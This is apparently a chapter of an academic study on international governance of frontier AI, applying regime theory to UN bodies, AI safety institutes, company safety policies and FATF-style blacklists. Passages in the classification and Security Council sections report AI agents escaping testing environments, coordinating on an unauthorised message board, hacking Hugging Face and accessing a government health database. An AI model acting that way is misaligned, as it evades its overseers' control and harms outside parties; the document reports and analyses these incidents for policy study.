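Keohane and Nye did not expect their model to work everywhere. It needs what they called complex interdependence, a situation with three features:

- Societies have many channels of contact, including lower-level officials, companies and researchers as well as heads of government.
- Issues have no fixed ranking, so military security does not automatically come before trade, health or the environment.
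- Governments do not use military force against each other within the region, or on the issue, in question.

They treated this as an ideal type, the opposite extreme from the realist picture, and thought most real situations fell between the two. Relations between Canada and the United States come close to it, unlike those between two armed rivals that trade little.

Frontier AI has plenty of such channels, since its companies hire staff, sell models and work with testers across borders. But these channels exist partly because Washington permits them, and the June directive showed that a government can close many of them within hours.

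The biggest obstacle is that governments rank some issues above others. With the directive, the US government put a security concern ahead of an American company's business and its foreign customers' needs. Chip controls also put security first, although the US decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China shows that commerce sometimes takes priority. The model suits less dangerous subjects better. Governments could discuss labels for AI-generated pictures or a common format for incident reports without their defence ministries taking over the talks.

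Whether the condition about military force holds depends on which states are involved. The United States is very unlikely to threaten Japan or the Netherlands with war over AI. But the United States and China are each preparing for a possible war with the other, and either could use advanced AI in it. No government is known to have attacked another to stop it from training a model, so the condition holds in that narrow sense. Even so, a government that fears a future war may refuse to let a majority vote decide what its laboratories can build.

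The model should therefore work best among American allies and on subjects with low military stakes. It should work worst for rules on the most capable American and Chinese AI systems, which are the rules many advocates of an international AI body most want.

Even where the three conditions hold, Keohane and Nye accepted that a powerful government can destroy a regime if it is willing to accept the consequences. The United States came close to doing this with the monetary system it had helped design at Bretton Woods in 1944. Other governments could exchange dollars for American gold at a fixed price until August 1971, when President Nixon ended the arrangement. The system of fixed exchange rates collapsed within two years. The International Monetary Fund, which had overseen it, survived and took on other work.

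A rough calculation shows how far a majority can push a strong state. Suppose an AI regime would be worth 10 points a year to the United States, but other members keep outvoting it, which reduces the value to 7. The United States could instead form a smaller club with its own rules, worth 8 points a year after a one-time loss of 5 points to set it up. Over three years, staying gives 21 points and leaving gives 19. After five years the totals are equal, and over ten years leaving is better by 75 to 70. So the majority can outvote the strongest member for a while, but to keep that member it has to offer something the member can't easily get elsewhere. The UN's AI processes currently offer the United States little of that kind.

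### Classifying problems and fixing meanings

Keohane and Nye's model is mostly about how governments use an organisation. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argue that the organisation's own officials also have power. They criticise both realists and institutionalists for treating international organisations as tools of states. In the case studies they read, they found officials with their own agendas, sometimes in conflict with member states.

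This explanation draws on the sociologist Max Weber. People in modern societies tend to accept decisions that an office makes under general rules, even when they would resent the same decision from an individual. Officials also gain authority from specialised knowledge that politicians lack. Both kinds of authority work best when the officials appear neutral. UN peacekeeping staff, for instance, work hard to show that they are not a tool of any great power.

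Barnett and Finnemore give the World Bank as an example. Its influence over development policy was far greater than its share of aid to poor countries would suggest, and they attribute the difference to its experts and its reputation for being apolitical. The comparison is suggestive, but the Bank also lends money, and nobody knows how much influence a given amount of lending should produce. Strange, whom they cite as an opponent, held that international organisations are simply the agents of states.

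Officials use their authority, among other things, to classify people and events. The UN refugee agency distinguishes refugees from economic migrants, exiles and other people living outside their country. Its definition strongly influences who gets treated as a refugee, which can change thousands of lives without any state gaining or losing resources. Barnett and Finnemore add that the agency's staff came to see refugees as powerless by definition, and so did not think they had to consult them about being sent home.

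Officials can also define a broader idea. "Security" once meant safety from foreign armies, which put generals and defence ministries in charge. When UN officials argued that it also covered threats to individuals, including threats from their own governments, they gave others a reason to act. During the struggle against apartheid, the Security Council came to classify human rights abuses in South Africa as a security threat, which gave the UN grounds to get involved there.

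Barnett and Finnemore think organisations can also create new interests, such as an interest in promoting human rights. This would be a deeper kind of feedback than a change in incentives, because a government would come to want something it had not wanted before. It is also harder to prove, because a government may adopt the language of human rights either because it has changed its mind or because its diplomats have learned that such language wins votes.

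Their approach explains how certain behaviour becomes possible or likely, but it does not offer a law that predicts when an organisation will succeed. They also warn that the devotion to general rules that gives a bureaucracy authority can make it follow procedure at the expense of its purpose. For example, an AI agency might keep checking whether developers had completed a test from 2026 long after new models had made that test useless.

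Classification already matters for AI. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone could classify this as computer crime, poor security at one company, or loss of human control over AI. If it is classified as poor security, the matter is largely closed once OpenAI fixes its testing environments, but if it is classified as loss of control, other governments have reason to ask about every laboratory that runs similar agents.

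The UN's own expert body, the Scientific Panel on AI, described the attack in a brief on AI agents just as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A delegate from a country with no AI industry could now cite a UN panel instead of a company's blog or a newspaper.

However, the Panel lacks the World Bank's advantage of having knowledge that others cannot easily get, which is where Barnett and Finnemore say expert authority comes from. OpenAI knows far more about its agents than any panel that works from existing research. Because the Panel can offer independence, governments may reasonably trust its account of OpenAI more than OpenAI's own. But if developers stopped publishing details of their failures, the Panel would have much less to classify.

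### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, in a resolution it adopted without a vote. The Panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policy. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The resolution limited both to non-military uses of AI, which spared the Assembly an argument over weapons but left out much of what the United States and China care about most.

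In a recorded vote in February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the forty members Guterres had proposed, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States' chips and laboratories gave it no extra votes. It had let the resolution creating the Panel pass a few months earlier, somewhat as the satellite powers had once accepted principles that they did not expect to burden them.

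A realist can reasonably reply that Washington could accept losing the vote because the Panel cannot demand a developer's records or delay a release. The vote shows that the Assembly controls appointments to its own bodies. It does not show that a majority could prevail on something more consequential, such as compulsory access to OpenAI's records, because Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states, let alone companies.

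The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under the 2025 resolution, its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so states do not have to negotiate a binding text. The Dialogue gives governments without AI laboratories influence over the agenda because they can raise the subject at regular meetings. The co-chairs have slightly more influence because they choose what to include in the summary. No developer had to change its testing or delay a model as a result of the meeting.

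In the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. This rise is better evidence of the technology's effect on the UN than of the UN's effect on governments, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just after the earlier debate, and governments would have taken an interest in AI whatever the UN did. The UN's contribution is easier to see in the material available to speakers, such as the Panel's brief.

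### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on risks from frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and France controlled the calendar during its month, so it could put the subject on the Council's programme without having more computing capacity than the United States.

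France's permanent seat on the Security Council is a holdover from 1945, so the case doesn't show that any state could have done the same. But elected members also hold the presidency, so Kenya or Norway could call a similar meeting during a term on the Council.

France tried to define AI as a security issue. It said that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The South African precedent suggests how much such a classification can achieve. The Council can order states to act, and if it ordered them to regulate their AI developers, the order would reach companies through national law.

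Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, can veto such an order. Calling AI a security matter also moves it into the area where, in Keohane and Nye's terms, votes and networks count least. France may have drawn more attention to AI by describing it this way, while making the strongest states less willing to give up control.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded by telling the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, China answered from the opposite position. The Center also reports that, on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Council could give states a place to argue, but much of the urgency came from what companies'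 agents had been doing.

According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie suggested that how states talk about a breach can show whether the norm still exists, especially whether the offender makes excuses. Excuses, like the secrecy of embassy bugging in Krasner's example, suggest that the offender still accepts the norm. Kratsios rejected global governance openly and made no excuses, so at least on that question the Council had no shared norm to invoke. A shared norm against letting AI agents break into other people's systems is more plausible, since hardly any government would defend the practice.

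### The September call

Two days before the briefing, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, as well as von der Leyen for the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

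The leaders want developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Their most ambitious request is for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems pass agreed capability thresholds.

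The list of signatories is some evidence against a simple realist reading. Australia, Singapore and the Commission had all joined Pax Silica, yet all three backed a statement that Washington did not. Their dependence on American technology did not stop them from joining a different coalition on safety, although signing committed them to little. The statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory, as Hindustan Times points out.

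These countries may be able to go ahead without the great powers. Hasenclever and colleagues report evidence that international regimes don't always need a dominant power, including regimes that formed without one in the Arctic and between East and West during the Cold War. This counts against the theory of hegemonic stability as a general rule. The theory holds that one dominant state has to pay for making and enforcing rules, because everyone else would rather use them for free. Duncan Snidal's explanation is that a few sizeable states can share the cost if each realises that the arrangement may collapse without its contribution.

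For example, suppose an AI evaluation institute costs 50 million euros a year, and each of six countries values it at 15 million. Four of them could split the bill at 12.5 million each and still benefit, but three would each have to pay more than 16 million, which is more than the institute is worth to them. If only four join, each can expect the institute to close if it leaves, so each has a reason to keep paying.

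The 22 leaders' countries could plausibly afford an institute like this. Their money would pay for staff, computers and research on how to test models, but it would not give the staff a right to examine an unreleased model at OpenAI or DeepSeek. For that, the staff would need the company's consent, an order from its home government or a market-access condition like the one LaForge and Orr propose, so the institute's power would come partly from companies or governments.

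The call has probably had more effect on the agenda than on any developer. Guterres welcomed it and repeated its main proposal, that states should explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. This gave an idea from Finland and Norway the support of the UN's highest official, who could keep raising it after the leaders had left.

### Guterres's one-year request

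Guterres raised the issue again in November 2026, when he gave governments a year to agree on a way of handling AI's risks that would include every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He argued that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology.

The secretary-general commands no army and cannot make law, so a request like this relies almost entirely on his office and his reputation for neutrality. A deadline adds some pressure on governments that a general appeal lacks. Diplomats can ask for meetings before it, journalists can ask afterwards why governments missed it, and a government that wants to stall has to explain the delay. But a developer planning a release for the following spring has no new duty unless a government creates one.

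Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to press states for most of the year. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Either can block a candidate who seems likely to use the office to press for rules it doesn't want.

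## How embedding states and developers makes rules costly to abandon

A majority in an international body can push a strong member only so far before that member leaves. In the earlier calculation, the United States lost 5 points by leaving an AI regime and was better off outside it after ten years. If it had lost 15 points instead, staying would still have been better at that point, by 70 to 65.

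Embedding makes rules harder to abandon, even if no one penalizes those who leave. An embedded state or developer that left would lose or have to rebuild memberships, posts, routines and relationships. Keohane and Nye likewise thought that networks between governments were hard to disrupt once established. A company that builds its work around a safety promise may also find that promise hard to abandon.

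### How the costs build up

Suppose Norway joins a group of countries that test AI models together. Over the next two years it hires eight testers, appoints an official to deal with the group and rewrites its testing manual to match the group's methods. Japan then stops testing models for hacking skills because Norway already tests for them, and Norway relies on Japan's tests for biological risks. Each step makes leaving more disruptive, and the disruption affects different people.

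| Stage | What leaving would now cost | Who would mostly bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Norway joins | Embarrassment over a broken promise | The minister who signed |
| Norway creates posts and routines | Reassigning staff and rewriting procedures | The testers and their managers |
| Others plan on Norway's conduct | Japan's test results, and trust in Norway's next promise | Ministries that use the results, and diplomats |
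| Norway leaves | Building its own biological tests | Whoever is in government when it needs them |

A company goes through similar stages when it publishes a safety policy. It appoints someone to run the policy, its engineers build the safeguards, and staff, customers and regulators come to expect those safeguards.

The person who decides to leave may face very little of the disruption that follows. A prime minister can win votes by leaving the group while other people have to rewrite the testing manual. Embedding therefore restrains a government or company only if the people who would face the disruption have some influence over the decision.

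Embedding can also fail because the rule becomes more burdensome to follow. Suppose breaking a promise would do a developer 10 points of harm through lost trust, departing staff and the work of rebuilding procedures. The developer will keep the promise if keeping it does 3 points of harm. If more capable models raise that harm to 30, the developer will break the promise, even though the promise is as embedded as before.

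### The network of AI institutes

The closest real example to the Norwegian one is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that test AI. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the network described its members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B for the launch.

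Joint work is useful partly because two institutes can test the same model and get different scores, for example if one gives the model more time on each question or marks its answers more strictly. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and published its first guidance on testing methods. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out everything a model can do and keep proper logs. Agreeing on methods is mostly a coordination problem in Stein's sense, since an institute that uses its own method mainly makes its own results harder for others to use.

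A member that left could still read the guidance, because it is public. It would no longer help draft the next guidance, which will pay particular attention to AI agents, and it would probably lose some informal help. It might also lose access to unpublished material. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. If members share those details with each other, a departing institute would find them harder to replace than anything else it lost.

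Kenya would lose much more by leaving the network than the United States would, since the United States has leading laboratories of its own. The network's guidance also builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency. An American exit would probably hurt the other members more than it would hurt the US institute.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, see an advantage in having many overlapping groups, because the whole system can survive a failure at any one point. That would protect the other members if one left. But a state would also lose less by leaving a group, since it could get much of the same information through another.

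Kerry and colleagues also describe rules that survived a backer's departure. A US agency appointed the first board of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names. The US government later ended its formal connection, and the board became accountable to internet users, companies and other interested groups. Domain names still work, so ICANN passes the backer test fairly well. But its problem was easy, because everyone wants a web address to lead to the same place.

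The network of institutes has changed its purpose somewhat. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. A realist might suspect that the network kept the United States as a member by asking less of it. If so, continued American membership is weak evidence of the original norm's strength.

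### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently left so many international organisations that its withdrawals offer a rough test of how hard it is for a state to leave. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. On 7 January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the UN's main climate treaty, which the United States had ratified in 1992.

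The United States had belonged to the WHO since 1948 and had been its largest funder. American scientists worked in its offices and helped it choose the flu strains for each year's vaccines. The country had therefore completed the first three stages in the table decades earlier, but it still left in January 2026. It gave the required year's notice but did not pay the dues that the WHO said it owed. American health officials, who had not made the decision to leave, could then no longer count on early information from the organisation.

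The second American departure from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, shows that such costs can still be real, though a later president bore them. The United States left the agency at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. During the second absence, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI without an American vote. The Biden administration argued that staying away helped China to shape standards, and agreed to pay more than 600 million dollars in arrears to return. President Trump then decided to leave for a third time, with effect from 31 December 2026.

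These withdrawals suggest that embedding alone will not keep a great power in an organization its leader wants to leave. An AI network founded in 2024 has far weaker ties to its members than the WHO had to the United States. Embedding may work better on smaller states. Argentina announced it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but nearly all the other members stayed, perhaps because they could not replace what it gave them, or because they liked the organization.

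The United States was still a member of the network of institutes when the network met in July 2026, after a review that had ended US membership of dozens of other bodies. This is weak evidence of embedding, because membership commits the United States to almost nothing and gives it some useful information. The evidence would be stronger if the network asked for something the US government disliked, such as test results for unreleased American models, and the United States still stayed.

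### The Seoul commitments

Companies, like states, can join an agreement and later ignore it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.

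Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep risks below those thresholds, it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them instead of halting work on a model.

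METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index*, a review of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that Z.ai still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish one. More than a year after the deadline, these two companies had not met the clearest duty in the agreement and had faced no formal penalty.

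There is some evidence that the Seoul agreement influenced some companies. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the agreement, so Seoul cannot have caused it. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. They might have done so eventually without a promise, but the deadline probably explains at least why all five published in the same month.

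A published framework creates posts and routines, but these restrain a company only if someone in those posts can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to the release decision.

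They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and quotes Mistral's complaint that the index penalises developers who release their models openly. These are good reasons to treat the grades cautiously, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

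### Whether companies kept only the easy promises

If companies promise only what they already do, compliance can be high even though the promises have no effect. Studies of treaties face the same problem with states. For AI companies, the best evidence comes from an earlier set of promises that the Biden White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

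Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so a company that kept a promise but had published no evidence of it scored zero on it.

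The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
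| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The study's abstract gives a lower average score for weight security, 17 per cent, because it counts Palantir as scoring zero, while the detailed results give it full marks. Some companies may also have had good security without disclosing it, since describing defences can help attackers. The high score for watermarks overstates what companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically, although the other half still averaged 84 per cent.

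The scores partly fit the suspicion that companies kept the easy promises. All 16 reported what their models could do, which a company looking for customers would do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect this gap arose because the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

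The scores can't show whether signing changed what the companies did, because the researchers did not measure what they were doing beforehand. Suppose one company went from 75 to 80 per cent after signing and another from 20 to 45. The second would have improved five times as much but would still score much lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise six months after making it, partly to show whether they have changed anything.

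Defenders of voluntary promises reply that a written promise brings in staff to carry it out, records of what they did and critics who can point to the text. The study is an example of such criticism, because the researchers would have had nothing to score without the commitments. A year after the first seven companies signed, *MIT Technology Review* asked them how they had kept each commitment, and six replied. Anthropic has a public page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. All this makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, though it doesn't prove that any company became safer.

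### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a view of a company's staff and routines. The original version set out the safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing models above certain capability levels. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the policy's revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the idea depended only on the company finding it embarrassing to miss a standard it had publicly connected with safety, not on ironclad promises.

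One of the standards required Anthropic to make it hard for users to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Its researchers built filters, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers. Other teams had to fit these into the live product, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Staff also had to get partners offering the models on other platforms to run the same filters. A Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate this work.

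Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its filters so robust without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. He was responsible for the work he describes, and his claim can't be checked against what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Still, he specifies who had to do what, and it is plausible that busy teams would otherwise have given the filters less attention.

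In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that it weakened only its promises about future safeguards and did not lower any already in place. Embedding would predict this, because the existing filters had engineers, running systems and customers used to them, while a pause that had never happened had none of these. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic could afford the filters but not the pause, so it would have made the same choice without any embedding.

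Anthropic's old policy was becoming harder to keep. The policy's higher levels implied that the company would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it nearly as much. In the terms of the earlier example, the loss from keeping the promise was rising from 3 points towards 30.

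The stated reason for the change closely resembles the game between two laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, on the condition that several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others could verify.

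The change did some damage to Anthropic's reputation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close outside observers of the company thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund agree that some people lost trust, and say Anthropic had let them believe the pledge was firmer than it was. A footnote in the second version of the policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already considered an actual pause unlikely.

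Embedding can also backfire. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers expensive duties or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it, and the staff who run the tests are under pressure to find that the model falls just short. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its models had approached some thresholds without clear evidence that they had passed them. Such pressure could do the most harm in these unclear cases.

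Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly replaced the pledge with requirements to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which the company calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outsiders can notice a missed report deadline more easily than a failure to pause over a risk that only the company can measure. But Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress, and it can rewrite the policy without the consent of other companies or governments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

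Companies had already begun weakening their promises by the time Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to do so. Anthropic's footnote about competitors dates from October 2024, and OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025. Company promises may be harder to abandon once legislators copy them. Frameworks like Anthropic's served as a model for laws in California and New York and for the EU's code of practice, so a developer that drops its voluntary framework may still be legally required to publish one. A government would then be enforcing an idea that came from a company's policy.

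### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This would put a person inside the company who works for someone else, which Karnofsky's account lacks. Williams and Freund note that under version 3.0, Anthropic has to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a lot from the published text.

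An evaluator working on site at an AI company could learn about a dangerous model months before its release. Sending the evaluator away would also be a definite act that staff and journalists could ask about, unlike a gradual change in how the company interprets its own thresholds. How much this would restrain OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the terms. If the company chooses and pays the evaluators, approves what they publish and can end their contracts, it could easily get rid of a critical one. It would be much harder to remove evaluators appointed by an independent body for a fixed term.

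On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, which could embed the accord in the companies' posts and routines. But the accord is voluntary and, as Görgen pointed out, it names no public authority to receive the auditors' reports. A company that left in the first months would have had few routines to rebuild. It would mainly have risked displeasing a president whose government had switched off two of Anthropic's models that June, so the pressure to stay would have come mainly from the government's power rather than the accord's own norms.

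The promises of 2023 could show what happens when such a backer leaves. President Biden left office in January 2025, three weeks after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. His successor rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' commitments. Researchers could score the same 16 companies on the same 30 indicators again to see which practices had continued without the president who had asked for them. A fall in the scores would suggest that the companies had been responding to the White House. If the scores held up, the researchers would still need to ask the companies' staff whether the practices had continued because of the promises or because customers had wanted them all along.

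## How outsiders penalise those who break a rule

Like the White House Accord, most international AI bodies cannot punish a company that breaks a rule. But a breach can still cost the company money if others act on what these bodies publish. Suppose a UN panel reports that a developer released a model without the tests it had promised. A hospital might then cancel its contract with the developer, and an insurer might raise the developer's premium.

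### When breaking a rule pays

A simple inequality shows how large such penalties have to be. It is an illustration, not a tested theory. An actor that cares only about its own gains and losses complies if:

G ≤ p(L + R + M) + I

G is what the actor gains by breaking the rule, and p is the chance that the breach becomes known. L, R and M are what it then loses through legal penalties, damage to its reputation and exclusion from markets. I is the internal harm a breach does even if no outsider finds out, such as engineers resigning.

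Suppose a developer would gain 100 points by breaking a rule, and L is 50, R is 30, M is 120 and I is 10. The developer complies if 100 ≤ 200p + 10, that is, if p is at least 0.45. Each of the other rows changes one of these figures.

| Case | Condition for compliance | Lowest p that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100 ≤ 200p + 10 | 0.45 |
| No legal penalty (L = 0) | 100 ≤ 150p + 10 | 0.60 |
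| No loss of markets (M = 0) | 100 ≤ 80p + 10 | None |
| Gain of 400 instead of 100 | 400 ≤ 200p + 10 | None |

An international body usually can't impose legal penalties. In this example, lost customers and a damaged reputation are enough to deter the developer without them if at least 60 per cent of breaches come to light. If the developer didn't lose customers, it would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose at most 90 points. If the gain from breaking the rule rises to 400 points, perhaps because the first company with a new model expects to dominate the market, even certain detection doesn't deter the developer, because it can lose at most 210.

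The developer has to estimate all these figures in advance. If it overestimates how angrily customers would react, it may comply to avoid a penalty that nobody would have imposed.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Researchers have studied this kind of penalty most closely in banking. The G7 and several other governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks cost an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 dollars to carry out, and most of the money reached the hijackers through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. The political scientist Julia Morse gives these figures in a book talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, and describes FATF as a body with 39 member countries, no standing charter and no legally binding authority.

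FATF's members did not originally plan to punish anyone. According to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), the members could not at first agree even to publish a list of countries with good controls. In 2000 they began to name countries with bad controls, listing 16 within four months and 8 more the following year. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised the process, and by 2006 FATF had taken every country off the list.

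The current lists date from 2010. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes how a country gets listed. A team of about five experts studies the country's laws and visits for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report and settle its wording. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing but gets some time to improve. If it does too little, FATF publishes its name in February, June or October.

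The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts most of the countries it lists on its "grey list", which is for countries that have promised to fix their problems. Grey-listing does not restrict any payments. The "black list" is for countries that have made too little progress or are not cooperating. Up to 2020, FATF had asked its members to take countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea.

Banks nevertheless have a reason to act on the grey list, because they can be punished themselves. Regulators require them to know who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, but don't specify exactly who counts as risky. Morse puts the fines for such failures at close to 2 billion dollars in 2021. She also mentions a fine of 1.1 billion dollars for Standard Chartered over money laundering and sanctions breaches. A bank needs some measure of each country's risk, and FATF's list is public,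 precise and easy to put into a computer model.

Suppose a Philippine company is waiting for a payment from Germany while the Philippines is on the grey list. The German bank may ask for more documents, delay the transfer or charge more for it. If the extra checks cost more than the bank earns from its Philippine business, it may stop dealing with Philippine banks. Those banks then have a reason to ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do.

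Morse describes a similar case in the Philippines. Lending by foreign banks changed little when the country first went on the grey list, but fell sharply when FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. The companies that send migrants' earnings home became important advocates of a new law. Turkey belonged to FATF, so FATF could also threaten to suspend its membership.

### Whether the list changed laws and lending

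By Morse's count, about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. Morse compared the countries that FATF listed with those it did not. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of those FATF never listed. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had adopted one, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having done so. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, acted more slowly than some listed countries.

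The comparison is good evidence that listing sped up legislation, although FATF also told listed countries exactly what to fix, which may have helped by itself. It is harder to show that financial losses were the reason. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that they were, and that this kind of pressure works only if the international body is a credible judge of countries' policies and the countries are competing for investors' and lenders' money.

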